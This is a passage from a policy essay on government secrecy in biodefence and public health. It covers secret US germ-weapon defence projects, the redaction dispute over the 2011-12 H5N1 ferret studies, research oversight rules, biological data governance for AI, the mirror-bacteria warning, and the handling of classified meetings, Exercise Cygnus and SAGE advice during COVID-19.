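Accounts of who knew about the projects are incomplete. A CIA spokesman said the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant congressional committees on its work. Clarke said much the same about the Pentagon's work. Neither named the committees. Officials told Miller and colleagues that Clinton, who took a strong interest in germ weapons, received no briefing on any of the projects.

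### Whether the projects broke the treaty

Enemark considers Clear Vision the most likely breach of the treaty because the second paragraph of Article I uses the word "designed" rather than "intended". He compares the device to a rifle, which is designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. On this reading, a germ bomb is illegal whatever its owner intends to do with it. A State Department official had made a similar argument inside the government, holding that the treaty barred even a partial model.

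The CIA's best argument is that its device could not have worked as a weapon. That is a fair point about this device, but as a general rule it would let a state build every component of a bomb separately and call each one defensive. American law may have encouraged the CIA's view, because a 1990 statute exempts delivery systems for peaceful purposes, which the treaty does not.

The other two projects are easier to defend. Enemark considers the Nevada factory legally questionable because it contained nearly everything a weapons maker would need except a dangerous germ. He thinks Jefferson came closest to being permissible because it was meant to test a protective measure and would have made a very small amount of an agent already described in public.

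James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told the reporters that the work as they described it was "foolish, but not illegal". He objected to the secrecy. He thought such experiments could be justified if scientists and the public could examine them, but that when a secret programme became public, foreigners would ignore the lawyers' fine distinctions and assume the worst.

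### The case for secrecy

The government argued that studying threats also reveals weaknesses. If researchers find that a vaccine fails against a certain germ, or that a factory can escape detection, an attacker could exploit the finding, and fixing the weakness may take years. In a briefing published in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001), Clarke said of hostile countries that "the less information we give them about it, the better".

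This is a good reason to withhold findings, but a weaker reason to hide a project's existence. When a reporter asked whether the disclosures had done harm, Clarke said she did not think enough detail had come out to harm the programme. She also said that Jefferson's existence had never been classified, only details of its work. Complete secrecy was easier to justify for the Nevada project, which tested whether anyone would notice the factory. Announcing it would have ruined the test, but that reason no longer applied after the test ended in 2000.

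Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on biological weapons whom Enemark cites, proposed a compromise in which governments would describe their defensive programmes publicly in general terms but leave out technical details. A group of non-governmental organisations made a similar proposal to the convention's members in 2002. They accepted that governments might need to keep results confidential, but not the type of work or its location.

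In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare certain defensive sites and open them to inspection. Officials told Miller and colleagues that protecting projects like these was a significant reason for the rejection. Clarke denied any connection ("Absolutely not"), but then said one of the draft's faults was that it would reveal information about American biodefence. These two statements are hard to reconcile. At the least, the wish to keep defensive work secret counted against a system that might have exposed other countries' offensive work.

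### Whether secret defence makes rivals expect the worst

After an Army officer described plans for a new biodefence centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland, Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) warned in *Biodefense crossing the line* that some of the planned work might pass from defence into offence and so breach the convention. Richard Spertzel had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory and then for the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons. Enemark adds that the officer's summary of the centre's tasks could equally have described an offensive programme.

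Lawyers examined both Clear Vision and the Jefferson plan, so critics' claim that secret projects escape legal review is too strong for the events of 1997 to 2001. But the sponsoring agencies' own lawyers gave the first approvals, and nobody was responsible for considering the projects together. A former senior Clinton official conceded that somebody should have been.

The other claim is that rivals who discover secret defensive work will assume it is offensive and start offensive work of their own. American officials' suspicions of other countries offer some support for this, since other countries could be expected to judge American work the same way. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US commanders reportedly grew more worried about one germ after finding that captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies against it. In 2005 the State Department said that studies openly published by Chinese military scientists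 might help a weapons programme.

The Soviet evidence gives the critics less support. President Richard Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. Ken Alibek, the defector who described the factory at Sverdlovsk, wrote in his 1999 memoir, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." Enemark suggests that this disbelief may help explain why the Soviet Union continued its own programme. But Alibek joined that programme only in the mid-1970s, so he was partly reporting what older colleagues thought, and people who had built an illegal arsenal had an obvious interest in believing that the Americans had one too. The timing also does not fit the critics' argument, because Soviet officials distrusted American biodefence even though it was largely unclassified medical research for most of the years in question.

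Brugger (2001) reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that foreign governments reacted mildly to the disclosures of 2001. The attacks of 11 September came a week later and drew attention elsewhere. The plan to make the modified microbe caused some concern in Russia, according to an Associated Press headline of 5 September listed by the Acronym Institute (2001), a British disarmament group.

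Russia made its most prominent accusation in March 2022, after invading Ukraine, when it alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. UN officials said they knew of no such programme. In November the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. American funding for the laboratories had been public for years, so secrecy did not prompt the allegation. But the money came from DTRA, the agency responsible for the Nevada factory, and that history makes it harder for the agency to persuade doubters that it has nothing to hide.

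No public evidence shows that any country started or expanded a weapons programme because of the three American projects. The critics argue more convincingly that, although suspicion arises with or without secrecy, a government that has concealed its defensive work has less evidence to offer when someone accuses it.

### Compliance review after 2001

Spending on civilian biodefence grew from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005, and much of the new work on threats went to the Department of Homeland Security. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) describes the laboratory the department was building at Fort Detrick. Its design allowed the entire building to be certified for the most sensitive intelligence. The government expected more than 95% of the laboratory's staff of about 120 to eventually need top-level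 clearances.

In August 2005 the department ordered a treaty review of all relevant research. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation sets out how the process worked in 2008:

1. The laboratory or contractor answers a checklist and describes the project, including the reason for doing it.
2. Analysts in a compliance office check the project against the treaty and American law. They also ask whether outsiders might mistake it for a violation.
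3. The office puts the project in one of three categories, according to how much concern it raises.
4. Senior officials on a Compliance Review Group decide whether it may proceed. They see the least worrying projects on paper, but the scientist or manager in charge must brief them on the most worrying ones. Every member has to agree.
5. The project manager receives a written decision and must return for another review if the work changes significantly.

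Homeland Security generally required approval before work could start, whereas Pentagon projects went ahead unless somebody stopped them. The Pentagon's review group met only when needed, and the department's many branches had no common criteria for review. The difference matters because the Pentagon had a much larger biodefence budget, $913 million in 2007 compared with $136 million at Homeland Security. The intelligence agencies, which had produced Clear Vision, were still designing a review system in 2008.

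The Department of Homeland Security used its own staff to review its research. Pasco, the department's compliance manager, told a Senate committee that the programme had 14 staff and a 2009 budget of about $2.8 million, and that it gave "objective and independent review". But the department later testified that the programme's office reported to the second-ranking official of the science directorate, which paid for the research.

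Participants at a 2008 meeting in Washington disagreed about whether other agencies should help review an agency's projects. Many thought formal outside review would be slow and unnecessary, because respect for the treaty was part of agency culture and colleagues elsewhere would notice a problem. Others said that agencies had a conflict of interest in judging their own projects, and wanted outside review for the few that came close to violating the treaty. The Nevada factory supports the second view, because informal contact had not brought it to the attention of the White House.

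The number of assessments also raises doubts about how closely the senior group could examine each one. In an email titled *Conversation Followup*, Luetkemeier (2011), a contractor in the compliance office, counted 558 assessments since the group's first meeting in January 2006. The group had met eleven times, or about once for every 50 assessments. By then, the office's lead could let a project begin before the group considered it, if the project almost certainly raised no concern.

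Luetkemeier was writing to Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had investigated Sverdlovsk, and the figure became public through Meselson's archive. The department files its decisions in an internal database. The government put its 2004 treaty declaration online, and the State Department publishes an unclassified version of its yearly report on arms control compliance, but neither explains how reviewers judged particular classified projects.

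Canada shows that a government can disclose more. Three experts from outside government, all with Secret clearances, audit its military programme every year. They are briefed on every project, including the classified ones. They also visit laboratories and talk privately with staff, then publish a report on the unclassified part. Canada's programme is far smaller than America's, which makes a full audit easier, but the United States could audit only its most worrying projects in the same way.

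In July 2019 the Homeland Security compliance office still covered the convention and served the whole department, according to slides by O'Donnell (2019), a manager there. It is unclear whether the procedure had changed by 2026. A later version of the Department of Defense directive kept the provision for review groups "as necessary". A 2018 Air Force instruction described by the Federation of American Scientists requires even the most restricted programmes to obey treaties. It also requires officials to protect those programmes from unnecessary exposure during inspections. The convention still has no inspectors. Its members created a working group in 2022 that may discuss verification, but Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress unlikely.

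## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The biodefence projects of 1997 to 2001 were secret from the start, but the US government never classified the two bird flu studies that it paid for. In December 2011, after university scientists had finished the work and one of them had described it at a conference, officials asked two journals to leave out some of the details. Four months later the officials changed their minds, partly because they had found no workable way to give the details to some people and not others.

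### What the two studies reported

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013) reports 615 confirmed human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013. The true death rate is probably lower than these figures imply, because doctors are more likely to test people who are seriously ill. Nearly everyone who caught the virus had been in close contact with infected poultry. It did not pass easily between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

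The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to study whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each group produced a form of the virus that spread this way between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's could kill ferrets that received it directly, but none of those that caught it through the air died. Neither study showed that the virus would spread between people.

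### Redaction, then reversal

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The editors of *Science*, where he planned to publish, referred his manuscript to the NIH. In October the NIH sent it, along with Kawaoka's, to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government on dual-use research (peaceful research whose results could also cause harm). In 2005 the board had approved two papers on the flu virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. This time it unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions but omit the data and methods that would let others repeat the experiments. The NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the recommendation public on 20 December.

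The journals were free to refuse. In 2005 the Department of Health and Human Services had tried to discourage another journal from printing a paper on botulinum toxin, and the journal published it anyway. *Nature*, which had Kawaoka's paper, and *Science* both agreed in principle to cut the details. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that they agreed on the condition that the government find a way to give the missing material to scientists who needed it.

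On 20 January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind. They extended it, and a year later 40 researchers declared it over, according to *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a small group of flu and public health experts, who recommended publishing both papers in full.

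The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised manuscripts, saw unpublished data on how the virus was changing in nature and received a classified security briefing, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence behind its decision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

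The majority thought that Fouchier's revised paper would not enable anyone to cause harm soon, because his virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the findings to help scientists watch for dangerous strains, and feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding useful health information. The six dissenters thought the virus seemed as dangerous as its natural parent and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that natural viruses would evolve in the same way as the laboratory ones, or that existing surveillance could catch a contagious strain before it spread.

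Accounts differ on what the government told members about sharing the details privately. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that officials had told them it "wouldn't be possible". But the board wrote in November, in NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), that officials had not yet identified a method and were still exploring the idea. Either way, members had to choose between full publication and none, so the vote does not show how many would have preferred something in between. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that the review process was flawed.

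*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June, after a separate dispute with the Dutch government.

### Why classification did not fit

American policy treats research of this kind as either classified or free to publish. President Ronald Reagan set this rule in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. The administration worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open publication contributed little to the problem.

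The directive requires agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify it where national security requires control. An agency should decide whether to classify research before awarding a grant, and review its grants periodically afterwards. It may impose other restrictions only if a statute provides for them.

Classification would have come too late for the H5N1 papers. Gottron and Shea report that the NIH did not know its grants had produced dual-use results until the researchers submitted their manuscripts. By then Fouchier had spoken in Malta, and editors in two countries had copies. A US classification marking would not have bound a Dutch scientist in Rotterdam or a journal in London. To classify even the Wisconsin paper, officials would have had to argue that the government controlled the results of a university grant, and that a study of flu in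 ferrets was clearly related to national security.

Classification would also have defeated the purpose of the research. The people who could most use the findings included health workers and veterinarians tracking bird flu in Asia and the Middle East, few of whom could have obtained an American security clearance. Full publication would make the findings available to them and to everyone else.

### The plan to share details with vetted scientists

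The board's original advice depended on a third option, a secure system through which legitimate scientists and health officials anywhere could read the missing details. The Department of Health and Human Services began designing one but judged it infeasible for these two papers. According to Gottron and Shea, somebody would have had to define which information to restrict, store it, vet present and future readers in many countries, and punish those who passed it on. A reader who built on the restricted data might also be unable to publish the new work.

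Export control law also complicated the plan to withhold details. The United States restricts the transfer of sensitive technical information to foreigners, including those working in American laboratories, but exempts fundamental research. Alice Gast, who had recently co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, told National Public Radio that the exemption holds only while researchers share their results openly. The two groups lost it when they agreed to hold details back. The board's March meeting needed American and Dutch export licences so that foreign experts could attend and read the revised papers, on printed copies that they had to return. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, which concerns a later dispute over making horsepox virus in a laboratory, notes that export controls would have kept the unpublished H5N1 details from the American government's public health partners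 abroad.

The plan might also have reduced the supply of virus samples to study. Scientists who prepare flu vaccines rely on countries to send them samples, and Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples a few years earlier because it feared it could not afford the resulting vaccines. In 2011, WHO members agreed to share samples in return for a share of the benefits of research on them. The WHO experts worried that a country might send fewer samples if the US government decided who could read the results.

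None of this rules out selective sharing. The government already vets scientists who want to handle certain dangerous microbes, and Gottron and Shea suggest that this might serve as a model. But officials had no international version ready when the board met again in March 2012, about three months after they had said they would try to set one up. In May 2012 *Nature* announced that it would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future. Four years later, Harris (2016), a researcher at the University of Maryland, was still advising a National Academies committee on options for limited communication.

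### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government could use export law to block publication. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that anyone sending the detailed findings outside the European Union needed an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). EU rules on dual-use goods cover technical information about H5 bird flu viruses. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the American debate had taken the Dutch government by surprise, and it saw the permit as the only tool available.

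Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export permit, saying that his work was basic research and therefore exempt. He could have faced up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine for publishing without one. After officials met privately with scientists and security experts in The Hague on 23 April, he applied under protest, and the government approved the export on 27 April.

Fouchier's employer went to court over the principle, and in September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government. According to Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, the court thought that the work was not basic research because making an airborne H5N1 virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves what counted as basic. It also rejected the argument that the methods were already public, because Fouchier had gone beyond them and *Science*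 had considered the results new enough to print.

In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding whether the research was exempt. The court reasoned that Fouchier had suffered no harm to remedy because he had received his permit. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports the court's position that the lower court should never have taken the case. As in the Progressive case, the work was published and the courts never settled whether the government had been entitled to stop it.

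Enemark proposes that governments in this position be able to grant a narrower permit that allows authors to send findings to selected recipients abroad. This would give officials an alternative to a ban, but the recipients would need vetting, and scientists would lose much of the credit that comes from publication.

### Whether redaction would have helped

Supporters of redaction thought the full papers would save an attacker time. Fouchier and two colleagues replied that methods for creating similar viruses were already in print. Enemark finds this unconvincing because gathering scattered knowledge into one clear account, as a paper does, takes time and skill. The government had made the same point about Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article in 1979. However, research on past weapons programmes suggests that written instructions are often not enough, because much of the necessary skill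 comes from working in an experienced, well-run team.

Accidents may have been a greater danger than attacks. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, whom Enemark cites, estimated a nearly 20% chance that such research would accidentally infect a laboratory worker over ten years. Publication could encourage less careful laboratories to repeat the experiments. But redaction would have reduced this risk only where it prevented the work, and not at laboratories that already had the viruses.

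Scientists who opposed redaction said that a paper nobody can replicate is hardly a scientific paper. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, made this argument in an exchange with the journalist Carl Zimmer, who printed it in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*. The botulinum discovery of 2013 supports his argument, because withholding the genetic sequence delayed the finding that an existing antitoxin worked.

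Supporters of publication claimed early warning as its main public benefit. Each of the genetic changes that Fouchier's group identified had already appeared separately in natural viruses, so health officials could look for strains that combined them. Paul Keim, the board's chairman, doubted that surveillance was good enough to catch such a strain in time, or that there would be enough effective vaccine if the strain were caught.

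Enemark points out that the estimated risks and benefits both depend partly on how dangerous the virus is to people, which is unknown. If it is milder than the board first feared, instructions for making it are less useful to an attacker, but knowing about it is also less useful to public health. More evidence about the danger would therefore not settle the argument by itself.

No public evidence connects either paper to an attack or a laboratory outbreak. This is only weak support for publishing, because biological attacks are rare and failed attempts may never come to light. There is better evidence on whether the research helped surveillance. H5N1 apparently spread among American dairy cows for two months or more before officials identified it in March 2024, which supports the dissenters' doubts about early detection. But once laboratories had samples, they could check the virus's genes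 for worrying mutations identified in earlier experiments. This suggests the research was more useful for assessing a known outbreak than for detecting a new one.

### Rules for dangerous biological research since 2012

The H5N1 dispute led the government to intervene earlier, when it decides what research to fund. A policy issued at the end of March 2012 told agencies to review all their life science projects for seven types of experiment on certain dangerous microbes and toxins. Where an agency found a serious risk, it had to agree on safeguards with the researchers. If those were not enough, it could ask the researchers to redact the work voluntarily, classify it or stop funding it. The NIH reviewed 785 projects that used these microbes and toxins and designated ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on flu.

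Even this policy could conflict with export law. Gottron and Shea explain that if an agency makes security review before publication a condition of a grant, the work no longer counts as fundamental research and may need export licences.

In November 2012 the board proposed four signs that an H5N1 finding might need restricted communication: the new virus could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, vaccines and treatments were inadequate, and someone could misuse the finding with little extra information or skill. It admitted that applying these signs took judgement. A finding with only some of them might still qualify.

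After a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review by the health department, which did not name its reviewers or publish their reasoning. In February 2019 *Science* revealed that the department had approved further H5N1 work by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it. The department defended its silence by saying that grant applications contain confidential information.

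A single policy covering both dual-use research and enhanced pandemic viruses was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Until then, agencies had to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make a disease agent more harmful or transmissible, with significant consequences for society. They also had to end funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life science grants for up to five years.

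The order also called for a public source of information about the projects that institutions report, including those that agencies stop, with exceptions for national security and intellectual property. Publishing this information would correct the main weakness of the 2017 system. The NIH suspended dozens of projects in the summer of 2025. The White House then missed its September deadline for the new policy, so scientists had to apply a broad definition without detailed guidance. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argues that cautious use of oversight rules and public hostility towards virology since COVID-19 already deter scientists from studying how the cattle virus might evolve.

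The May 2025 order did not restrict the biological data that developers use to train AI, but some developers have set their own limits. Evo 2, an AI model released in February 2025, was trained on the DNA of many species. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, which made the model poor at predicting or designing such viruses. But anyone can download the model and, with suitable data, train it further.

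*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, therefore proposes controlling the data by sorting it into tiers. Most biological data would stay open, but access to a small part would be restricted, such as new data connecting a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. The H5N1 papers contain this kind of data. The proposal would need a trusted body to vet users across borders. The government failed to set up such a body in 2012, but the proposal would allow more time to build one. It could do little about data that scientists have already published.

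### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists chose to publish a warning about the danger of mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody can make a mirror cell.

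The group argued in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while evading much of their immune defence, which often works by recognising molecular shapes. The viruses and other microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it either. The group also released a 299-page technical report. It recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. The group did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

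They gave several reasons for openness. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away and would require major technical advances, so there was time to agree on limits. They also wanted other scientists to test their conclusions, and researchers, funders, governments and the public to discuss what to do. Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and scientists elsewhere might continue towards the same goal if nobody told them about the danger.

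The warning about mirror life posed a different information hazard from the H5N1 research in 2011. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished experiments whose details could help someone repeat them. The scientists who warned about mirror life were publicising an idea, and a reader who wanted to misuse it would still have to solve problems that the best-equipped laboratories had not solved. A government willing to work on it for years might treat the warning as a reason to pursue mirror life, but a secret warning could not have persuaded scientists around the world to stop. The scientists spent months assessing the danger privately before they published, so a small group still decided when everyone else would hear of it.

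## Classified meetings and assessments during COVID-19

When the COVID-19 pandemic arrived in early 2020, the American and British governments withheld material including discussions among officials, the report of an earlier emergency exercise and the papers of scientific advisers. Intelligence agencies then studied where the virus came from and kept most of their evidence secret. Only some of this material was formally classified.

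### The secure room at the US health department

On 11 March 2020, Reuters reported that the White House had ordered federal health officials to treat their top-level coronavirus meetings as classified. The article, *White House told federal health agency to classify coronavirus deliberations* (Roston and Taylor, 2020), cited four unnamed officials in the Trump administration. The officials said there had been dozens of these meetings since mid-January, on subjects such as the scope of infections, quarantines and travel restrictions.

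The meetings took place at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in a room for secret intelligence, where ordinary phones and computers are not allowed. HHS has such rooms because it would help respond to a biological or chemical attack. According to the sources, staff without security clearances, including government experts, could not attend. One source said a senior HHS lawyer who specialised in quarantine could not enter when complex questions about the subject came up, so his advice came late, at an unclassified meeting. A fifth source said someone had told him the matters were classified "because it had to do with China". Another official thought the aim was to keep the group small and prevent leaks.

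The sources said the National Security Council (NSC), the President's security staff, ordered the meetings to be classified, and that the Health Secretary, Alex Azar, resisted. Azar's office had held its own power to classify information since 2001, but according to the sources he did not want the meetings classified at all.

Most of the official replies were about the White House coronavirus task force, although Reuters had written about earlier meetings at HHS. The NSC's spokesman, John Ullyot, first said that the task force's meetings were unclassified. After the story appeared, he called it "fake news" and said the White House had never given the order it described, according to *Government officials respond to Reuters report on secrecy of coronavirus discussions* (Roston, Taylor and Erman, 2020). Azar and the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, said they were "perplexed", but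 they were also describing the task force, which Vice President Mike Pence had led only since the end of February.

The best evidence comes from a hearing on 12 March. In the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Robert Kadlec, the senior HHS official for emergency preparedness, confirmed that officials were meeting in "a classified room" but said that the content was not classified. They needed the room for secure video calls between agencies. Asked how many such meetings there had been since mid-January, he answered, "Too numerous to count, honestly." People without clearances had to be escorted in, which he called "an administrative challenge sometimes". Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, agreed that the restriction affected only access to the room. (Reuters attributed Kadlec's description of the room to Robert Redfield, who ran the Centers for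 Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC.)

A congressman asked Kadlec whether the arrangement kept expertise out, but nobody asked him about the lawyer. Kadlec said it did not keep expertise out, though his example was the White House Situation Room.

Officials have confirmed under oath the use of a secure room, the large number of meetings and the difficulty over clearances. Claims about the NSC's order, the exclusion of particular experts and the wish to prevent leaks still rest on unnamed sources, and no later inquiry appears to have settled them. In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Transcribed Interview of Dr Kadlec* (2022), Kadlec said the main White House official on the response in January and February 2020 was the senior director for countering weapons of mass destruction. People in that job routinely work in secure rooms, so the choice of room may have reflected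 habit rather than a wish to hide something.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Meeting in a secure room does not by itself classify what people say there, so Kadlec's statement could be true. But Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who specialises in classification, told Reuters that if officials met in such a room, shut out uncleared people and could not discuss the meetings with them afterwards, "it would be classified". The important question is whether participants could repeat what they heard. Reuters' sources said they could not describe the discussions because they were classified, but Fauci told Congress that he and his colleagues had been sharing the contents all along.

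The sources said the secrecy hampered the American response, but the lawyer's late advice is their only specific example. In a 2022 interview, Kadlec described larger failures: the CDC did not produce a working diagnostic test on time, and planners badly underestimated how many infected people had no symptoms. The Chinese authorities had put the figure at 1%, but it was almost 50% among infections on the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship. Closed meetings did not cause either failure. A wider group might have questioned the planners' assumptions sooner, though there is no evidence in the record that an excluded expert would have done so.

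### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 the British government held a three-day exercise, codenamed Cygnus, to rehearse a severe flu pandemic. About 950 people from government departments, the health service and local emergency groups took part. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that could infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people.

The final report, completed in 2017, concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons. One concern was that social care might not be able to look after the patients that hospitals planned to send home.

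The government did not publish the report. *The Guardian* printed a leaked copy in May 2020, and the health department released it that October, after a hospital doctor, Moosa Qureshi, had sought it under freedom of information law. Protecting candid discussion might justify holding the exercise in private, but not withholding its lessons from the people who would have to apply them. *The MJ*, a local government magazine, reported evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the lessons had been kept secret from councils. This was a serious gap because councils in England are responsible for social care.

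In *Module 1*, the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2024), found that governments had failed to learn enough from past exercises and that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because it focused on flu. Publishing the Cygnus report could have alerted councils to the weakness in social care. It would have done much less to improve mass testing or contact tracing, because the exercise began when the disease was already widespread.

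The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that the government had fully addressed only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020. Secrecy was not the main reason the work remained unfinished, since the officials responsible had been able to read the exercise report all along. But members of parliament, councils and journalists could have asked about progress if they had known what the lessons were. Hallett recommended that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. The UK Government (2025) gave an update on this recommendation in June 2025 but did not list it as closed.

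### The scientific advisers' papers

British ministers said in early 2020 that they were following the science, but the public could read little of the advice they received from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of government and university scientists. The government at first kept the members' names secret, citing their security and independence. It released a first batch of papers on 20 March, three days before it announced a national lockdown. It published a list of participants in early May, after *The Guardian* had revealed that the Prime Minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, attended meetings, and released the minutes at the end of that month.

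In March officials suggested that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early, an idea known as "behavioural fatigue". More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking to see the evidence. Members of SAGE's own behavioural subgroup later said the idea had not come from them. While SAGE's papers were secret, outsiders could not tell whether the claim was scientific advice, a minister's hunch or something in between, so they could not easily correct it.

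The inquiry published its second report, on political decisions, on 20 November 2025. According to the UK Government, it made 19 formal recommendations. One is that governments should routinely publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups during an emergency, with exceptions for matters such as national security and personal safety. Its first report had criticised a lack of outside challenge and a tendency towards groupthink among advisers.

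The second report also cited a modelling estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. This figure measures the effect of delay, and it would be wrong to attribute those deaths to secrecy. SAGE was not recommending a full lockdown in early March. Earlier publication would have exposed its reasoning to criticism when criticism could have made the most difference, but nobody can show that ministers would have acted sooner.

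### Trump's wish to avoid a panic

President Donald Trump said he had understated the danger of the virus to avoid a panic, which is not a legal ground for classification. On 7 February 2020, he told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded call that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe flu. Later that month he told the public that it would disappear. In another recorded interview, on 19 March, he said, "I wanted to always play it down," adding that he did not want to create a panic.

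Scientists were already openly discussing much of what Trump told Woodward, and readers of medical news could have found the same warnings, so this concealment differed from classification. Trump gave people who relied on him for information a more reassuring account than he gave in private.

The recordings became public in September 2020, shortly before Woodward published his book *Rage*. Critics said he should have released them in the spring. He replied that he had needed time to check whether what Trump told him was true.

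### Research on whether people panic

Disaster researchers have studied for decades how people in danger behave, mostly by collecting accounts from survivors and examining official records. For example, after eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979, the sociologist Norris Johnson examined police interviews with people who were there. He found that many had tried to help those around them and that most had not known others were being crushed, although newspapers had described a selfish stampede.

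*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a review of such work, gives three objections to panic as an explanation of how crowds behave:

- Survivors often have little information, so it is hard to say that they acted unreasonably. Someone who runs towards a blocked exit looks irrational only to people who know that it was blocked.
- Detailed case studies and earlier reviews conclude that panic is rare.
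- People in fires, earthquakes, hurricanes and other emergencies commonly help each other.

The review includes exceptions, such as evacuations in which people acted individually and failed to coordinate. The research also has limits that matter for COVID-19. It lacks accounts from people who died, and survivors may prefer to remember their own kindness. Most of the cases are sudden physical disasters that people face together, whereas the danger in a pandemic lasts for months and may come from the people nearby.

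Expecting panic can cause harm. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, a 2026 review, describes how responders to a fire in an event hall might withhold a clear warning to keep order, and so put more lives at risk.

Some studies of COVID-19 appear to contradict disaster researchers' finding that panic is rare, but both may be right, because the disaster research counts what people do while these studies count how they feel. *Panic, Psycho-Behavioral Responses, and Risk Perception in the Earliest Stage* reports that 23.39% of the people it surveyed in China experienced panic, compared with 5.6% to 13.2% in pre-pandemic studies. The behaviour and feelings it associated with panic included repeatedly taking one's temperature, feeling nervous in crowds and worrying about the future. These are signs of distress, and some of them are reasonable during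 an epidemic. *Research on influencing factors of public panic during infectious disease pandemics* likewise defines panic as a fear and anxiety reaction that "can prompt" irrational behaviour.

China's experience also offers little support for withholding information. *The manifestation and causes of public panic in the early stage* describes fear growing while accurate official information about the disease was slow to appear. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, after he warned colleagues about the new illness. The outbreak was also getting worse, so these events do not prove that the delay caused the fear, but withholding information did not prevent that fear.

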